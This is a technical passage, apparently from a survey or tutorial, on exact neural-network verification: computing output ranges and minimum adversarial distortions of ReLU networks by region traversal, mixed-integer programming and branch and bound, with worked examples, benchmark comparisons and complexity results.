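The L₁ ball lies inside the L₂ ball, which lies inside the box, so the output ranges are nested too. But the maximiser moves to the opposite side of the origin when either ball replaces the box. Along the diagonal, where both inputs equal t, the output is 4t for positive t. For negative t, it stays at zero until t = −0.25 and then rises faster, as 6|t| − 1.5, overtaking the positive side at |t| = 0.75. The box extends to |t| = 1, but the L₂ ball reaches only 0.71 and the L₁ ball 0.5. Enlarging the L₂ ball to a radius of 1.07 would move its maximum back to the negative side.

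The example also shows why each region needs an optimisation problem and not just the dual-norm formula. In region 101 the output is x₁ + 3x₂, whose maximum over the whole L₂ ball is √10, or about 3.16, at (0.32, 0.95). But that point is in region 100, where the output is a different function. Adding the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ lowers the maximum in region 101 to 2.83.

### Clipping to valid inputs

For an L∞ ball, restricting the attacker to valid inputs only shortens some sides of the box. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a pixel at 0.98 can vary from 0.93 to 1. For L₁ and L₂ balls, the same restriction adds two linear inequalities per feature. The set remains convex and the type of problem in each linear region doesn't change, but the dual-norm formula no longer gives exact extremes.

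Checking the ball and the box separately doesn't restore exactness. For example, suppose three pixels all start at 0, the L₂ ball has radius 1, and a unit has the argument x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1.6. The argument can reach about 0.13 on the ball and 0.4 on the box of valid inputs, so neither test rules out the unit switching on. On their overlap, the argument never exceeds √2 − 1.6, or about −0.19, so the unit is always off. Proving this requires a small convex optimisation.

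Clipping can also weaken a gradient attack when it is done as a separate step. Many L₁ attacks project a step back onto the ball and then clip the result to valid values. *Mind the box* (2021) shows that this is not the same as projecting onto the overlap of the ball and the valid range. For example, if x₀ = (0.9, 0.5), valid values run from 0 to 1 and the L₁ budget is 0.5, a gradient step might land on (1.9, 0.9). Projecting onto the ball gives (1.4, 0.5), and clipping gives (1, 0.5), which uses only 0.1 of the 0.5 budget. The nearest point in the overlap is (1, 0.9), which uses all of it. *Mind the box* proves that the exact projection onto the overlap is never closer to x₀ than the two-step version, and reports that it improves an existing L₁ attack. A comparison between exact search and a gradient attack on a clipped L₁ ball therefore needs to use the exact projection, or the attack will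 look worse than it should.

### Unions of convex sets

If a perturbation set has gaps or dents but is a union of convex pieces, we can search each piece separately and keep the largest and smallest outputs. In the previous section's example, where B consisted of two small squares, a second search started in the lower square finds the maximum of 4.5 that the first search missed. Tjeng and colleagues' method accepts any union of polytopes, which they note could cover changes such as filters applied to an image.

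Unions of perturbation sets in robust training research often combine norm balls of different types, as in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). In high dimensions, the L₁ ball usually extends beyond the L∞ ball along the axes, while the L∞ ball extends beyond the L₁ ball at its corners. An exact search over the union runs once for each ball.

Replacing a union of sets with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, doesn't change the largest or smallest output of a linear function. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the union, so its output is the same weighted average of their outputs. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses this fact inside a single linear region. If the region contains an L₁ ball of radius 1 and an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around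 the same 784-pixel image, it also contains their hull. The region is therefore guaranteed to contain an L₂ ball of radius 0.316, compared with 0.105 from the union alone.

The argument fails when the perturbation set consists of several separate regions. The example network's output never falls below 3.2 on the two small squares, but their hull also contains the strip between them, where the output falls to −0.2. The hull therefore gives a valid outer bound on the range, though it can be very loose.

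### Limits on how many features may change

An L₀ limit lets an attacker change only a small number of features, k, each by any valid amount. For colour images, *FocusBranch* (2026) counts each changed pixel once, even though a pixel consists of several numbers. The permitted set is again a union of boxes, one for each choice of k features, but there are far too many to search one at a time. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 2.4 trillion sets of five.

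A mixed-integer program can represent all these boxes together. Suppose that feature j can fall by at most r_j and rise by at most R_j. Give it a variable s_j that must be 0 or 1, and require

−r_j·s_j ≤ δ_j ≤ R_j·s_j,  s₁ + … + s_n ≤ k

Feature j can change only if s_j = 1, and at most k of the s_j can equal 1. If we let each s_j take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the convex hull of the perturbation set. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks* (2025) describes this hull as the intersection of a box and an L₁ ball with a different scale for each direction.

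If either input of the example network can vary between −1 and 1 while the other stays at 0, the permitted set is a cross made of two line segments, and the output range on it is [−0.5, 2]. The convex hull of the cross is the L₁ ball of radius 1, where the range is [−1, 2]. The hull happens to give the right maximum, but its minimum is too low because outputs below −0.5 require both inputs to change.

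Another approach analyzes larger sets of features, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. For example, six features have 15 pairs, but every pair is inside at least one of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. If none of these three sets allows an adversarial example when all four of its features can vary, no pair does either. If a set does allow one, that example may change more than two features, so the set needs further splitting. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) chooses coverings that keep the total analysis time low, and reports average speedups of up to 5.1 times over earlier work.

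The maximum of a linear function is much simpler to find. Each feature has a largest possible contribution to the output, and the maximum is the value at x₀ plus the k largest contributions. *FocusBranch* encloses a network's output between linear functions, then uses this sum to bound it. The sum isn't exact within a region, since the region's inequalities may rule out the combination of changes that produces it.

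### One output number

A regression network needs both ends of the output range, which takes one maximisation and one minimisation in each region.

A binary classifier usually computes the probability of class 1 by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to its last linear output, z. This output is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of class 1 divided by that of class 0. The sigmoid always increases with z, so the input with the largest log-odds also has the largest probability. Xu and colleagues therefore ignore the sigmoid during the search. They minimise the log-odds if the true class is 1 and maximise them if it is 0, so a labelled input needs only one optimisation per region. Decision thresholds can also be converted from probabilities to log-odds, with 0.5 becoming 0 and 0.2 becoming about −1.39.

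The largest change in log-odds may not produce the largest change in probability, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. Suppose the log-odds are 2 at x₀ and range from 0 to 5 over the perturbation set. The largest change in log-odds is the rise of 3, which raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.99, while the fall of 2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.5. To find the largest change in probability, we need to convert both ends of the range to probabilities before comparing the changes. The same applies to a regression network that predicts the logarithm of a price, if we want the largest change in the price itself.

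### Several classes

If z_i is the score of class i and y is the true class, then the margin of class i is m_i = z_i − z_y. Every margin is linear inside a region, so if B is a box, a classifier with Q classes needs Q − 1 linear programs per region, which is nine for a digit classifier. The regions are the same for every margin, so they only need to be traversed once.

Maximising each margin z_i − z_y is better than bounding the scores separately. Suppose z_y = x and z_i = x − 1, where x lies between 0 and 2. The margin is always −1, but separate bounds only show that it is at most 1, because the largest z_i is 1 (at x = 2) and the smallest z_y is 0 (at x = 0). Weng and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one class's output weights from the other's, so that the margin becomes the network's single output.

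Quick-to-compute bounds can still remove some classes before the search. A class cannot be the predicted class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest. Tjeng and colleagues eliminated an average of 6.57 labels per image this way for one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, and 3.14 for another with the same architecture but different training.

A positive margin for class i means that i scores higher than the true class, though a third class may score higher still. A targeted attack on label i must make z_i larger than every other class's score. Within a region where the network is linear, this is also a linear program if B has flat faces: maximise t subject to z_i − z_j ≥ t for every other class j. The attack succeeds if the maximum t is positive.

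### The probability of the true class

Networks with several classes usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(z_i) by the sum of these terms over all classes. Written with margins, the true class's probability is

p_y = 1/(1 + S),  S = the sum of e^(m_i) over the other Q − 1 classes

Xu and colleagues define the multi-class attack as minimising p_y. In each region they maximise S, and they state that the result is guaranteed to be optimal because S is convex. S is convex, but convexity gives this guarantee for minimisation, not maximisation. A convex function can have several local maxima, so a solver that climbs from one point may stop at a local maximum that isn't the largest.

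A region with one input and three classes is enough to show this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with x₀ = 0, and let the two margins be

m₁ = x − 1.25,  m₂ = −3x − 2.75

At x₀, the true class has a probability of 0.74. S increases with x there, so an ascent moves to x = 1, where the probability is 0.56 and the prediction is still correct. It misses x = −1, where the probability is lowest, at 0.42, and the network predicts class 2.

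Part of the guarantee still holds if B has flat faces. Its overlap with a region is then a polytope, and S reaches its maximum at one of the corners. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, and a convex function's value there is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners. Checking every corner would give the exact answer, but a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 of them. This method doesn't work for an L₂ ball, which has a curved surface instead of a finite list of corners.

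The margins give a cheaper guarantee. Let M be the largest margin over all classes and all permitted inputs. At the input where it occurs, S is at least e^M. At any permitted input, S has Q − 1 terms and none of them exceeds e^M. Therefore

M ≤ max log S ≤ M + log(Q − 1)

The margins thus determine the maximum of log S to within log(Q − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes. In the example, M is 0.25, so the lowest probability of the true class is between 0.28 and 0.44. We can tighten this range by using each class's own largest margin, −0.25 and 0.25. Then S is at most e^(−0.25) + e^(0.25), or 2.06, and the probability is at least 0.33. Evaluating the network at x = −1 gives 0.42, so the minimum is between 0.33 and 0.42. The interval becomes very narrow when only one other class comes close to having the highest score.

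The error doesn't affect whether the prediction can change, because softmax preserves the order of the scores and the margins determine this exactly. Xu and colleagues' case studies concern the order of the outputs, so they don't depend on the claim. With two classes, S has a single term that increases with the margin, so the guarantee holds.

### Minimum distortion under each norm

To find the minimum distortion, we swap the objective and one constraint. The distance from x₀ becomes the quantity to minimise, and the misclassification becomes a requirement. For each class i other than y, each region poses the problem

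minimise ‖x − x₀‖_p subject to m_i(x) ≥ 0, the region's inequalities and the valid ranges

The answer is the solution with the smallest distance over all classes and regions. The requirement includes ties because, with a strict inequality, there could always be another solution slightly closer to the decision boundary, so no nearest point would exist.

For L∞, the problem is a linear program that minimises one extra variable t, with −t ≤ δ_j ≤ t for every feature. For L₁, it is also a linear program, but each feature has its own bound t_j and the program minimises their sum. For L₂, it is a quadratic program that minimises the sum of squared changes under linear constraints. In tests by Jordan and colleagues on a 70-unit network that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, GeoCert took an average of 1.3 seconds per image for L∞ and 4.8 seconds for L₂.

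The encoding of the L₁ norm can greatly affect search time. Carlini and colleagues used a solver that accepted only linear constraints and ReLUs, so they wrote each absolute value as |z| = max(0, 2z) − z. This added 784 ReLUs to a network that had fewer than 100. For a normally trained network, the solver finished 38 of 90 searches under L∞ but only 6 of 90 under L₁. They also attribute the slower L₁ searches to larger starting distances, which required more binary search steps.

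GeoCert found an L∞ minimum distortion of 0.375 for the two-input example, where x₀ = (0, 0.5) and the decision flips at an output of 2.5. The output must rise by 1.5, and its gradient in region 100 is (2, 2). Dividing 1.5 by the dual norm of the gradient gives 0.375 again for L∞, 0.53 for L₂ and 0.75 for L₁. The point (0.375, 0.875) attains all three distances, and no other region contains a nearer point where the decision flips.

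Valid input ranges can change which adversarial example is nearest. If neither input may exceed 0.6, the output cannot reach 2.5 on the positive side of the origin. The nearest adversarial example is then on the other side, near (−0.92, −0.42), and the L∞ distance rises from 0.375 to 0.92. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a gradient-based method that also accounts for valid ranges. It projects onto the decision boundary of a local linear approximation within the valid box, and if that boundary doesn't intersect the box, it moves to the corner of the box nearest the boundary.

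### Shrinking the search region

The minimum-distortion problem does not limit how far from x₀ the search must go, so Xu and colleagues use the distance d* to the closest adversarial example found so far as the limit. They start in the region that contains x₀ and solve the problem there and in each region they visit. Whenever they find a closer adversarial example, they lower d* to its distance and restrict the search to points closer than that. An example from a gradient attack can supply the first value of d*.

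The restriction cannot exclude the true answer, even though the set shrinks during the search. All the sets are centred on x₀, and each contains all the later ones. By the argument in the previous section, single flips connect the region around x₀ to every region that meets the final set, without leaving that set. Each of these flips also passes the test against the earlier, larger sets, so the search reaches all of those regions.

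In the example under L∞, the first region gives d* = 0.375, and the search ends after examining the same three regions that GeoCert does when it sorts faces by distance alone.

Xu and colleagues usually restrict the search to an L∞ box of radius d*, whichever norm they are minimising. This is safe because the box contains the L₁ and L₂ balls of radius d*, but the search may cover regions it doesn't need to. In the example under L₁, d* is 0.75 and unit 2's argument is −1 at x₀. The argument can change by 1.5 on the box, so the search treats the unit as unstable. But it can change by only 0.75 on the L₁ ball, so the dual-norm test proves that the unit stays off.

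## Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

Branch and bound can skip most of the linear regions that region traversal has to visit. It computes an upper bound on the output over many regions at once and discards them all if the bound is no higher than an output it has already found. The answer is still exact because a discarded region cannot contain a higher output.

### Writing a ReLU with a 0/1 variable

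General-purpose solvers can run this kind of search if the network is written as linear constraints plus some variables that must be 0 or 1. Suppose an unstable unit has argument z and output h, and z lies between l (negative) and u (positive). Tjeng and colleagues give the unit one 0/1 variable, a, and require

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth, h ≤ z − l, holds automatically because z ≥ l. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third, h ≤ u, holds automatically. The constraints therefore permit exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU.

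The rest of the network is linear, so these constraints turn the search into a mixed-integer program. Each assignment of the 0/1 variables is an activation pattern. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to turn a program that checks a property into one that finds an extreme output by deleting the condition on the output and maximising or minimising the output instead. Finding the minimum distortion requires the same swap of objective and constraint as in region traversal.

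Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, y = max(x₁, …, x_m). Let x_i lie between l_i and u_i. Tjeng and colleagues first drop every x_i whose upper limit is no higher than another input's lower limit, since it cannot change the maximum. Each remaining input gets a 0/1 variable a_i, exactly one of which must be 1, and the constraints

y ≥ x_i,  y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i)

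where U_i is the highest upper limit among the other inputs. If a_i = 1, then y = x_i. If a_i = 0, the right-hand side is at least U_i, so the constraint rules nothing out. For example, take three inputs with ranges [0, 2], [1, 4] and [−1, 0.5]. The third never exceeds the second, so it drops out. The others give y ≤ x₁ + 4(1 − a₁) and y ≤ x₂ + (1 − a₂).

### Stable units and tighter bounds

Stable units, which are always on (l ≥ 0) or always off (u ≤ 0), don't need a 0/1 variable. Each variable can double the number of cases, so it helps to prove that as many units as possible are stable.

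Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to find l and u. It carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network, layer by layer. For first-layer units on a box this is exact, but in deeper layers it ignores the links between units. In the two-input example network on the box from −1 to 1,

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

the three units' outputs lie in [0, 2], [0, 1.5] and [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic combines the most favourable values and concludes that f lies between −2 and 8.5. But units 1 and 2 cannot both be on, and the true maximum is 4.5. A linear program that relaxes the ReLUs gives tighter limits and takes longer.

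Tjeng and colleagues' progressive bound tightening uses slower linear programs only where they might help. It starts with interval arithmetic and stops once the bounds show that a unit is stable, because tighter bounds would not simplify the mixed-integer program any further. Suppose f(x) feeds into three more units, whose bounds we first compute by interval arithmetic. The first has argument f(x) + 3, which is at least 1, so the unit is stably on. The second has argument f(x) − 9, which is at most −0.5, so the unit is stably off. The third has argument f(x) − 5, whose upper bound is 3.5, so it needs a linear program, which lowers that bound to −0.5 and shows that this unit is also stably off.

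The limits matter for unstable units too. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints reduce to Ehlers's triangle, whose upper edge is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Several earlier encodings replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For unit 2, where l = −2.5 and u = 1.5, this raises the upper edge at the origin from 0.75 to 1. Both encodings are correct when a is 0 or 1, but the looser one gives the solver weaker bounds for pruning.

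### Linear bounds without a solver

Linear programs become slow when a search needs thousands of bounds on a large network. The CROWN family of methods needs little more than matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast. To bound the output from above, it works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's unit outputs.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output with a line. If its weight is positive, use the triangle's upper edge. If its weight is negative, use a lower line αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1.
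3. The result is linear in that layer's arguments, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before. Repeat step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box by moving each input to one end of its range.

The slopes can make a large difference. Take the one-input network from the beginning, f(x) = 5·max(0, x) − 10·max(0, x − 1) + 6·max(0, x − 2), on the interval from 0 to 6. The upper edge for the third unit is 2x/3, and the lower line for the second is α(x − 1), so

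f(x) ≤ 5x − 10α(x − 1) + 4x = (9 − 10α)x + 10α

The maximum of the right-hand side is 54 for α = 0 and 10 for α = 1. For α = 0.9 it is 9, the same bound that the linear program over the triangles gives. The α-CROWN version searches for good slopes by gradient steps. Any slopes it tries give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

### Bound, split, prune

The true maximum in that example is 5, so even the best slopes leave a gap. Branch and bound closes it by splitting the problem into cases:

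1. Start with the whole problem on a list. Record the best output found so far, for example by a gradient attack.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on its output.
3. If the bound is no higher than the best output found, discard the subproblem.
4. Otherwise, run the network at a promising input, such as the one where the relaxation reaches its maximum, and update the best output if this input beats it.
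5. If the bound is still higher than the best output, pick an unstable unit and add two subproblems to the list, one with the unit on and one with it off.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

In the two-input network, the interval bounds on the output are −2 and 8.5. The output at (1, −1) equals the lower bound of −2, so we have the minimum without splitting. For the maximum, the earlier PGD run reached an output of 4 at (1, 1), which is below the upper bound of 8.5, so we split unit 1.

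When unit 1 is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so unit 2's argument is at most −0.5. Unit 2 is therefore off, and the output is at most 2·2 = 4. This half cannot exceed the 4 already found, so the search discards it. When unit 1 is off, it contributes nothing, and the output is at most 3·1.5 = 4.5. The point (−1, −1) attains 4.5, so the search ends. It computed three upper bounds, whereas region traversal made seven emptiness tests and solved twelve optimisation problems to find both extremes.

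The choice of which unit to split matters even here, since splitting unit 3 first would have left an interval bound of 8.5 in both halves. Better bounds can also make splitting unnecessary. With the upper edges of the triangles for units 1 and 2, the output is at most 4.25 − 0.125(x₁ + x₂), which never exceeds 4.5 on the box, and this proves the maximum. In general, a tighter bound takes longer to compute but leaves fewer cases to examine.

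A bound must take account of the splits already made. On the whole box, unit 2's argument −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 can reach 1.5. Requiring x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 doesn't narrow the range of either input, so interval arithmetic on the inputs would not show that unit 2 is off. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Since x₁ + x₂ is not negative in this half, adding β(x₁ + x₂) to the argument never lowers it, so an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the argument. With β = 1 the sum is −0.5 everywhere, which proves that unit 2 is off. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of β along with the slopes.

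The search always finishes because fixing every unit leaves a single linear region, where a linear program finds the exact maximum. If the search stops early, it still gives a proven range for the maximum, unlike region traversal. In the example, this range is 4 to 8.5 after the first bound.

### Case splitting in a logic solver

Reluplex also splits units into cases, but it grew out of solvers for logical formulas. We give it the network, the perturbation set and a condition such as f(x) ≥ 5, and it either finds an input that meets the condition or proves that none exists. It begins by treating each unit's z and h as separate variables linked only by linear constraints. If the current solution violates h = max(0, z) at some unit, Reluplex adjusts one of the two variables. It splits the unit into on and off cases only if these adjustments keep failing, so many units never need a split.

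Reluplex was still slow. According to Weng and colleagues, one query about a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units could take a few hours. Tjeng and colleagues found their mixed-integer method two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding minimum distortions. Ehlers's tool, Planet, chooses cases using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false assignments that satisfy a formula. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, now combines case splitting with bound propagation, so it is also a form of branch and bound. Marabou runs on CPUs, while α,β-CROWN runs on GPUs.

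These tools usually answer yes-or-no questions. To find a maximum, we can ask whether the output can reach some threshold, then raise or lower the threshold and ask again. Researchers have recently tried to speed up these queries by choosing better splits, reusing facts from earlier cases and tightening the relaxation.

### Choosing which unit to split

A common rule, BaBSR, uses the current relaxation to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, without trying any of them. Another, FSB, shortlists units by their BaBSR scores, then tries splitting each shortlisted unit and recomputes the bounds.

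Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose which unit to split by looking at the point where the relaxation fails. In the one-input network, this point is x = 1, where the whole error comes from the third unit, so that is the unit to split. A rule based on width would rank the second and third units equally, because their arguments both have ranges of width 6.

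Their method takes the corner of the box where the linear bound is worst, so it needs no linear program. It then scores each unit by multiplying the unit's error at that point by its weight in the bound. It counts only errors from the triangle's upper edge, because α-CROWN can already reduce errors from the lower line by changing that line's slope. Counting both kinds raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on one classifier of small colour images.

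*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spends longer on each branching decision, trying two successive levels of splits for each shortlisted unit. In Marabou, the method scores a unit higher if splitting it makes many other units stable in both halves. If a split stabilizes *a* units in one half and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), so stabilizing five in each half scores 2.3, but nine and one scores only 0.8. The method uses lookahead only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice duplicates the most work. The extra computation raised Marabou's time on an easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but lookahead reduced its time on a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

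We can also split several units before computing another bound. As a branch gets deeper, its bound usually improves steadily until it is good enough to discard the branch. Ren, Zhang and colleagues' *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) introduces BMiner, which uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many splits this will take, then makes that many before computing the next bound. If it overshoots, it searches backwards. α,β-CROWN's bounds occasionally get worse after a split because the slopes change, but in Ren and colleagues' tests at least 96.6% of steps went in the expected direction. A wrong estimate wastes time but doesn't affect the answer.

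### Reusing conflicts

When a solver proves that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it can record the combination as a conflict. In the two-input network, units 1 and 2 cannot both be on, or a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 in the 0/1 variables. The solver can then reject any other branch that violates this constraint without computing a bound.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry conflicts over from one query to the next. A combination that is impossible in one perturbation set is also impossible in any subset of it, so a binary search for the minimum distortion can reuse conflicts from larger radii, but not from smaller ones. Their theorem also covers stricter conditions on the output. For example, in a search for the maximum, conflicts found when testing whether f can reach 5 remain valid when testing whether it can reach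 6.

Solvers can also look for such facts before they reach a conflict. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) fixes each unstable unit on and then off, tightens the bounds with little computation each time, and records which other units this forces on or off. In the example, fixing unit 1 on forces unit 2 off. A SAT solver combines these implications to reject branches and to shorten recorded conflicts so that they rule out more branches.

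### Relaxing several units together

Triangles bound each unit separately, which limits how tight the bounds can be, whatever slopes are chosen. At the point (1, 0), units 1 and 3 of the two-input network both have an argument and an output of 1. The triangles allow each an output of 1.5 there, or 3 in total, but the true outputs of these two units add up to at most 2 everywhere in the box. The inequality h₁ + h₃ ≤ 2 therefore removes points that no choice of single-unit bounds can exclude.

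Computing such inequalities for every group of units takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three units at a time, selected with a score adapted from a splitting rule. In tests with Marabou, their method solved 301 of 344 queries about digit classifiers. Single-unit bounds solved 202, and joint bounds for nearly all units solved only 94 because most queries ran out of time.

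### The gains and their limits

Each row below compares the same verifier with and without a particular method. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 a set of small colour photographs. Times are averages per query or task.

| Method | Verifier and benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsaleh and colleagues | Marabou, minimum distortion for 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved |
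| Elsaleh and colleagues | Marabou, 491 queries on spacecraft docking | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved |
| Li and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 "Deep" network | 9.8 s, 1,699 branches | 7.1 s, 8 branches |
| Li and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 "Wide" network | 25.2 s, 33,533 branches | 30.9 s, 52,884 branches |
| Davis and colleagues | Marabou, 235 queries on regions defined by activation patterns | 30 solved | 47 solved |
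| Davis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, six image classifiers, proofs that need splitting | – | 15–24% faster |
| Davis and Wu | Marabou, MNIST | 102 proofs | 137 proofs |
| Davis and Wu | Marabou, aircraft collision avoidance | 40 timeouts | 15 timeouts |
| Ren and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 500 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | – | 17–29% less time |
| Shmuel and Katz | Marabou, 344 MNIST queries | 751 s, 202 solved | 619 s, 301 solved |

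Some of the averages combine very different results. On the Deep network, the median query needed only one branch even with the older rule, BaBSR, so a few hard queries account for nearly all of the fall in the average from 1,699 branches to 8. On the Wide network, the new rule was faster on 93% of queries but much slower on a few, which raised its average time. FSB had a lower average time than the new rule on three of the four networks that Li and colleagues tested. In Shmuel and Katz's experiments, 65 of the 99 additional queries solved were on one network. Ren and colleagues' method ranged from 44.7% faster to 16.7% slower on individual queries.

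The gains are also mostly larger in Marabou than in α,β-CROWN, which is already much better at these image benchmarks. Davis and Wu's method gave α,β-CROWN only one to four more proofs on each of four benchmarks of 200 queries. A method that speeds up proofs may not help to find extreme inputs. On a set of language-processing queries, Davis and Wu's method raised Marabou's proofs from 242 to 266 but lowered the counterexamples it found from 596 to 575. All these tests used queries with a fixed condition on the output, so the speedup for finding a full output range could be different.

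### Traversal compared with branch and bound

Xu and colleagues argue for traversal over mixed-integer programming mainly because traversal returns the network's linear function on every region of the perturbation set. We can use these functions to find, for example, where a credit score falls as income rises. Branch and bound discards most regions without computing their functions, which is an advantage if we need only the largest and smallest outputs.

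They also point out that traversal needs only a solver for linear or other convex problems, which users can choose to suit their question, and that a small perturbation set contains few regions. The early encodings did need an integer solver, which was a drawback, but α,β-CROWN does its own splitting and bounding. A small perturbation set also helps branch and bound, because fewer unstable units mean fewer splits.

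The argument for branch and bound is that it can prune much of the search. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 subproblems for a digit classifier with 512 ReLUs and 2,535 for one with 1,024. For one classifier trained to be robust, Tjeng and colleagues' solver needed no branching on the median image. By contrast, Vincent and Schwager's runway model had 93,298 regions with only two inputs. The networks and questions differ, so these figures don't give a speed ratio, but they show that a proof can need far fewer cases than a full map of a modest network.

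Traversal can use pruning too. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) adds it to the search for the minimum distortion. Its algorithm, LayerCert, visits the regions of the first layer in order of distance and divides each one into the regions of the next layer only when necessary. If a relaxation proves that a first-layer region contains no part of the decision boundary, LayerCert discards it and all the smaller regions inside it. In the paper's tests, LayerCert solved fewer convex problems and took less time than GeoCert, Jordan and colleagues' traversal algorithm, when GeoCert ordered regions by distance alone.

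No study seems to have compared the running times of traversal and branch and bound for finding an output range. The closest comparison is on minimum distortion. Lim and colleagues report that, within a limited time, GeoCert proved larger lower bounds than Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method. That task suits GeoCert's outward search, and both methods are older than α,β-CROWN. Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with branch and bound to future work.

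## Worst-case complexity of exact search

Region traversal and branch and bound both take exponential time on some networks. No exact method can be fast on every network unless a widely held assumption such as P ≠ NP is false. Complexity theorists proved this by constructing networks whose largest output gives the answer to a problem already known to be hard.

### Max-Cut as a ReLU network

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. The Max-Cut problem is to split the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard, meaning that if an algorithm solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size), every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

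Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network that turns Max-Cut into a search for the largest output. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each node, and two ReLUs for each edge:

max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i) = |x_i − x_j|

The output f is the sum of these terms over all the edges. If every input is 0 or 1, the nodes with input 0 form one group and the nodes with input 1 form the other. Each edge between the groups adds 1 to f and every other edge adds 0, so f is the size of the cut.

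Fractional inputs cannot give a larger output than the best choice of 0s and 1s. If we fix all the inputs but one, f is a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining input. Such a sum is convex, so it is largest at 0 or 1, and moving the input to the better end never lowers f. Doing this for each input in turn gives a point where every input is 0 or 1 and the output is at least as large as before. The maximum of f over the unit box is therefore the size of the largest cut, so an exact search that always finished in polynomial time would solve Max-Cut in polynomial time.

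For a triangle, f = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. The two smaller gaps between three numbers add up to the largest gap, so f is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. Its maximum is 2, for example at (1, 0, 0). This equals the largest number of edges that can be cut in the graph, because splitting three nodes into two groups always leaves at least two of them together, and the edge between those two is not cut.

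The network has a single hidden layer, and all its weights are 1 or −1. Allowing a small error doesn't make the maximum easier to find, because the maximum is a whole number and any estimate within 0.4 of it can be rounded to the exact value. The minimum is easy to find because f is convex, but reversing the signs of the output weights makes the minimum the hard one to find.

Relaxation alone gives only a trivial upper bound for this network, the number of edges in the graph. Each ReLU's argument lies between −1 and 1, so Ehlers's triangle relaxation allows an output of 1/2 when the argument is 0. Setting all the inputs to 0.5 makes every argument 0, and every edge can then count as 1. For a triangle graph, the bound is 3, while the true maximum is 2.

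Gradient attacks cannot always succeed either, since they run in polynomial time. Consider a square with nodes 1 to 4 in order around it. Grouping opposite corners cuts all four edges, so the maximum is 4, at (1, 0, 1, 0). A PGD run from (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) starts in a region where f = 2x₁ − 2x₄. It raises x₁ to 1, lowers x₄ to 0 and stops with an output of 2. One random start in three leads to 4. For a graph of ten separate squares, which needs only 40 inputs and 80 ReLUs, all ten must start well, and this happens once in 59,049 starts. (An exact search could solve this particular graph one square at a time, so it is hard only for the attack.)

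### How the number of regions grows

The Max-Cut network needs one input for every node, so the proof doesn't apply to networks with few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues study how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs, d, and the number of layers, ℓ, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026, presented at ICLR and extended in September 2026). They count the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has ℓ = 2.

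If each hidden layer has at most n units, the number of linear regions is

O(n^((ℓ−1)d))

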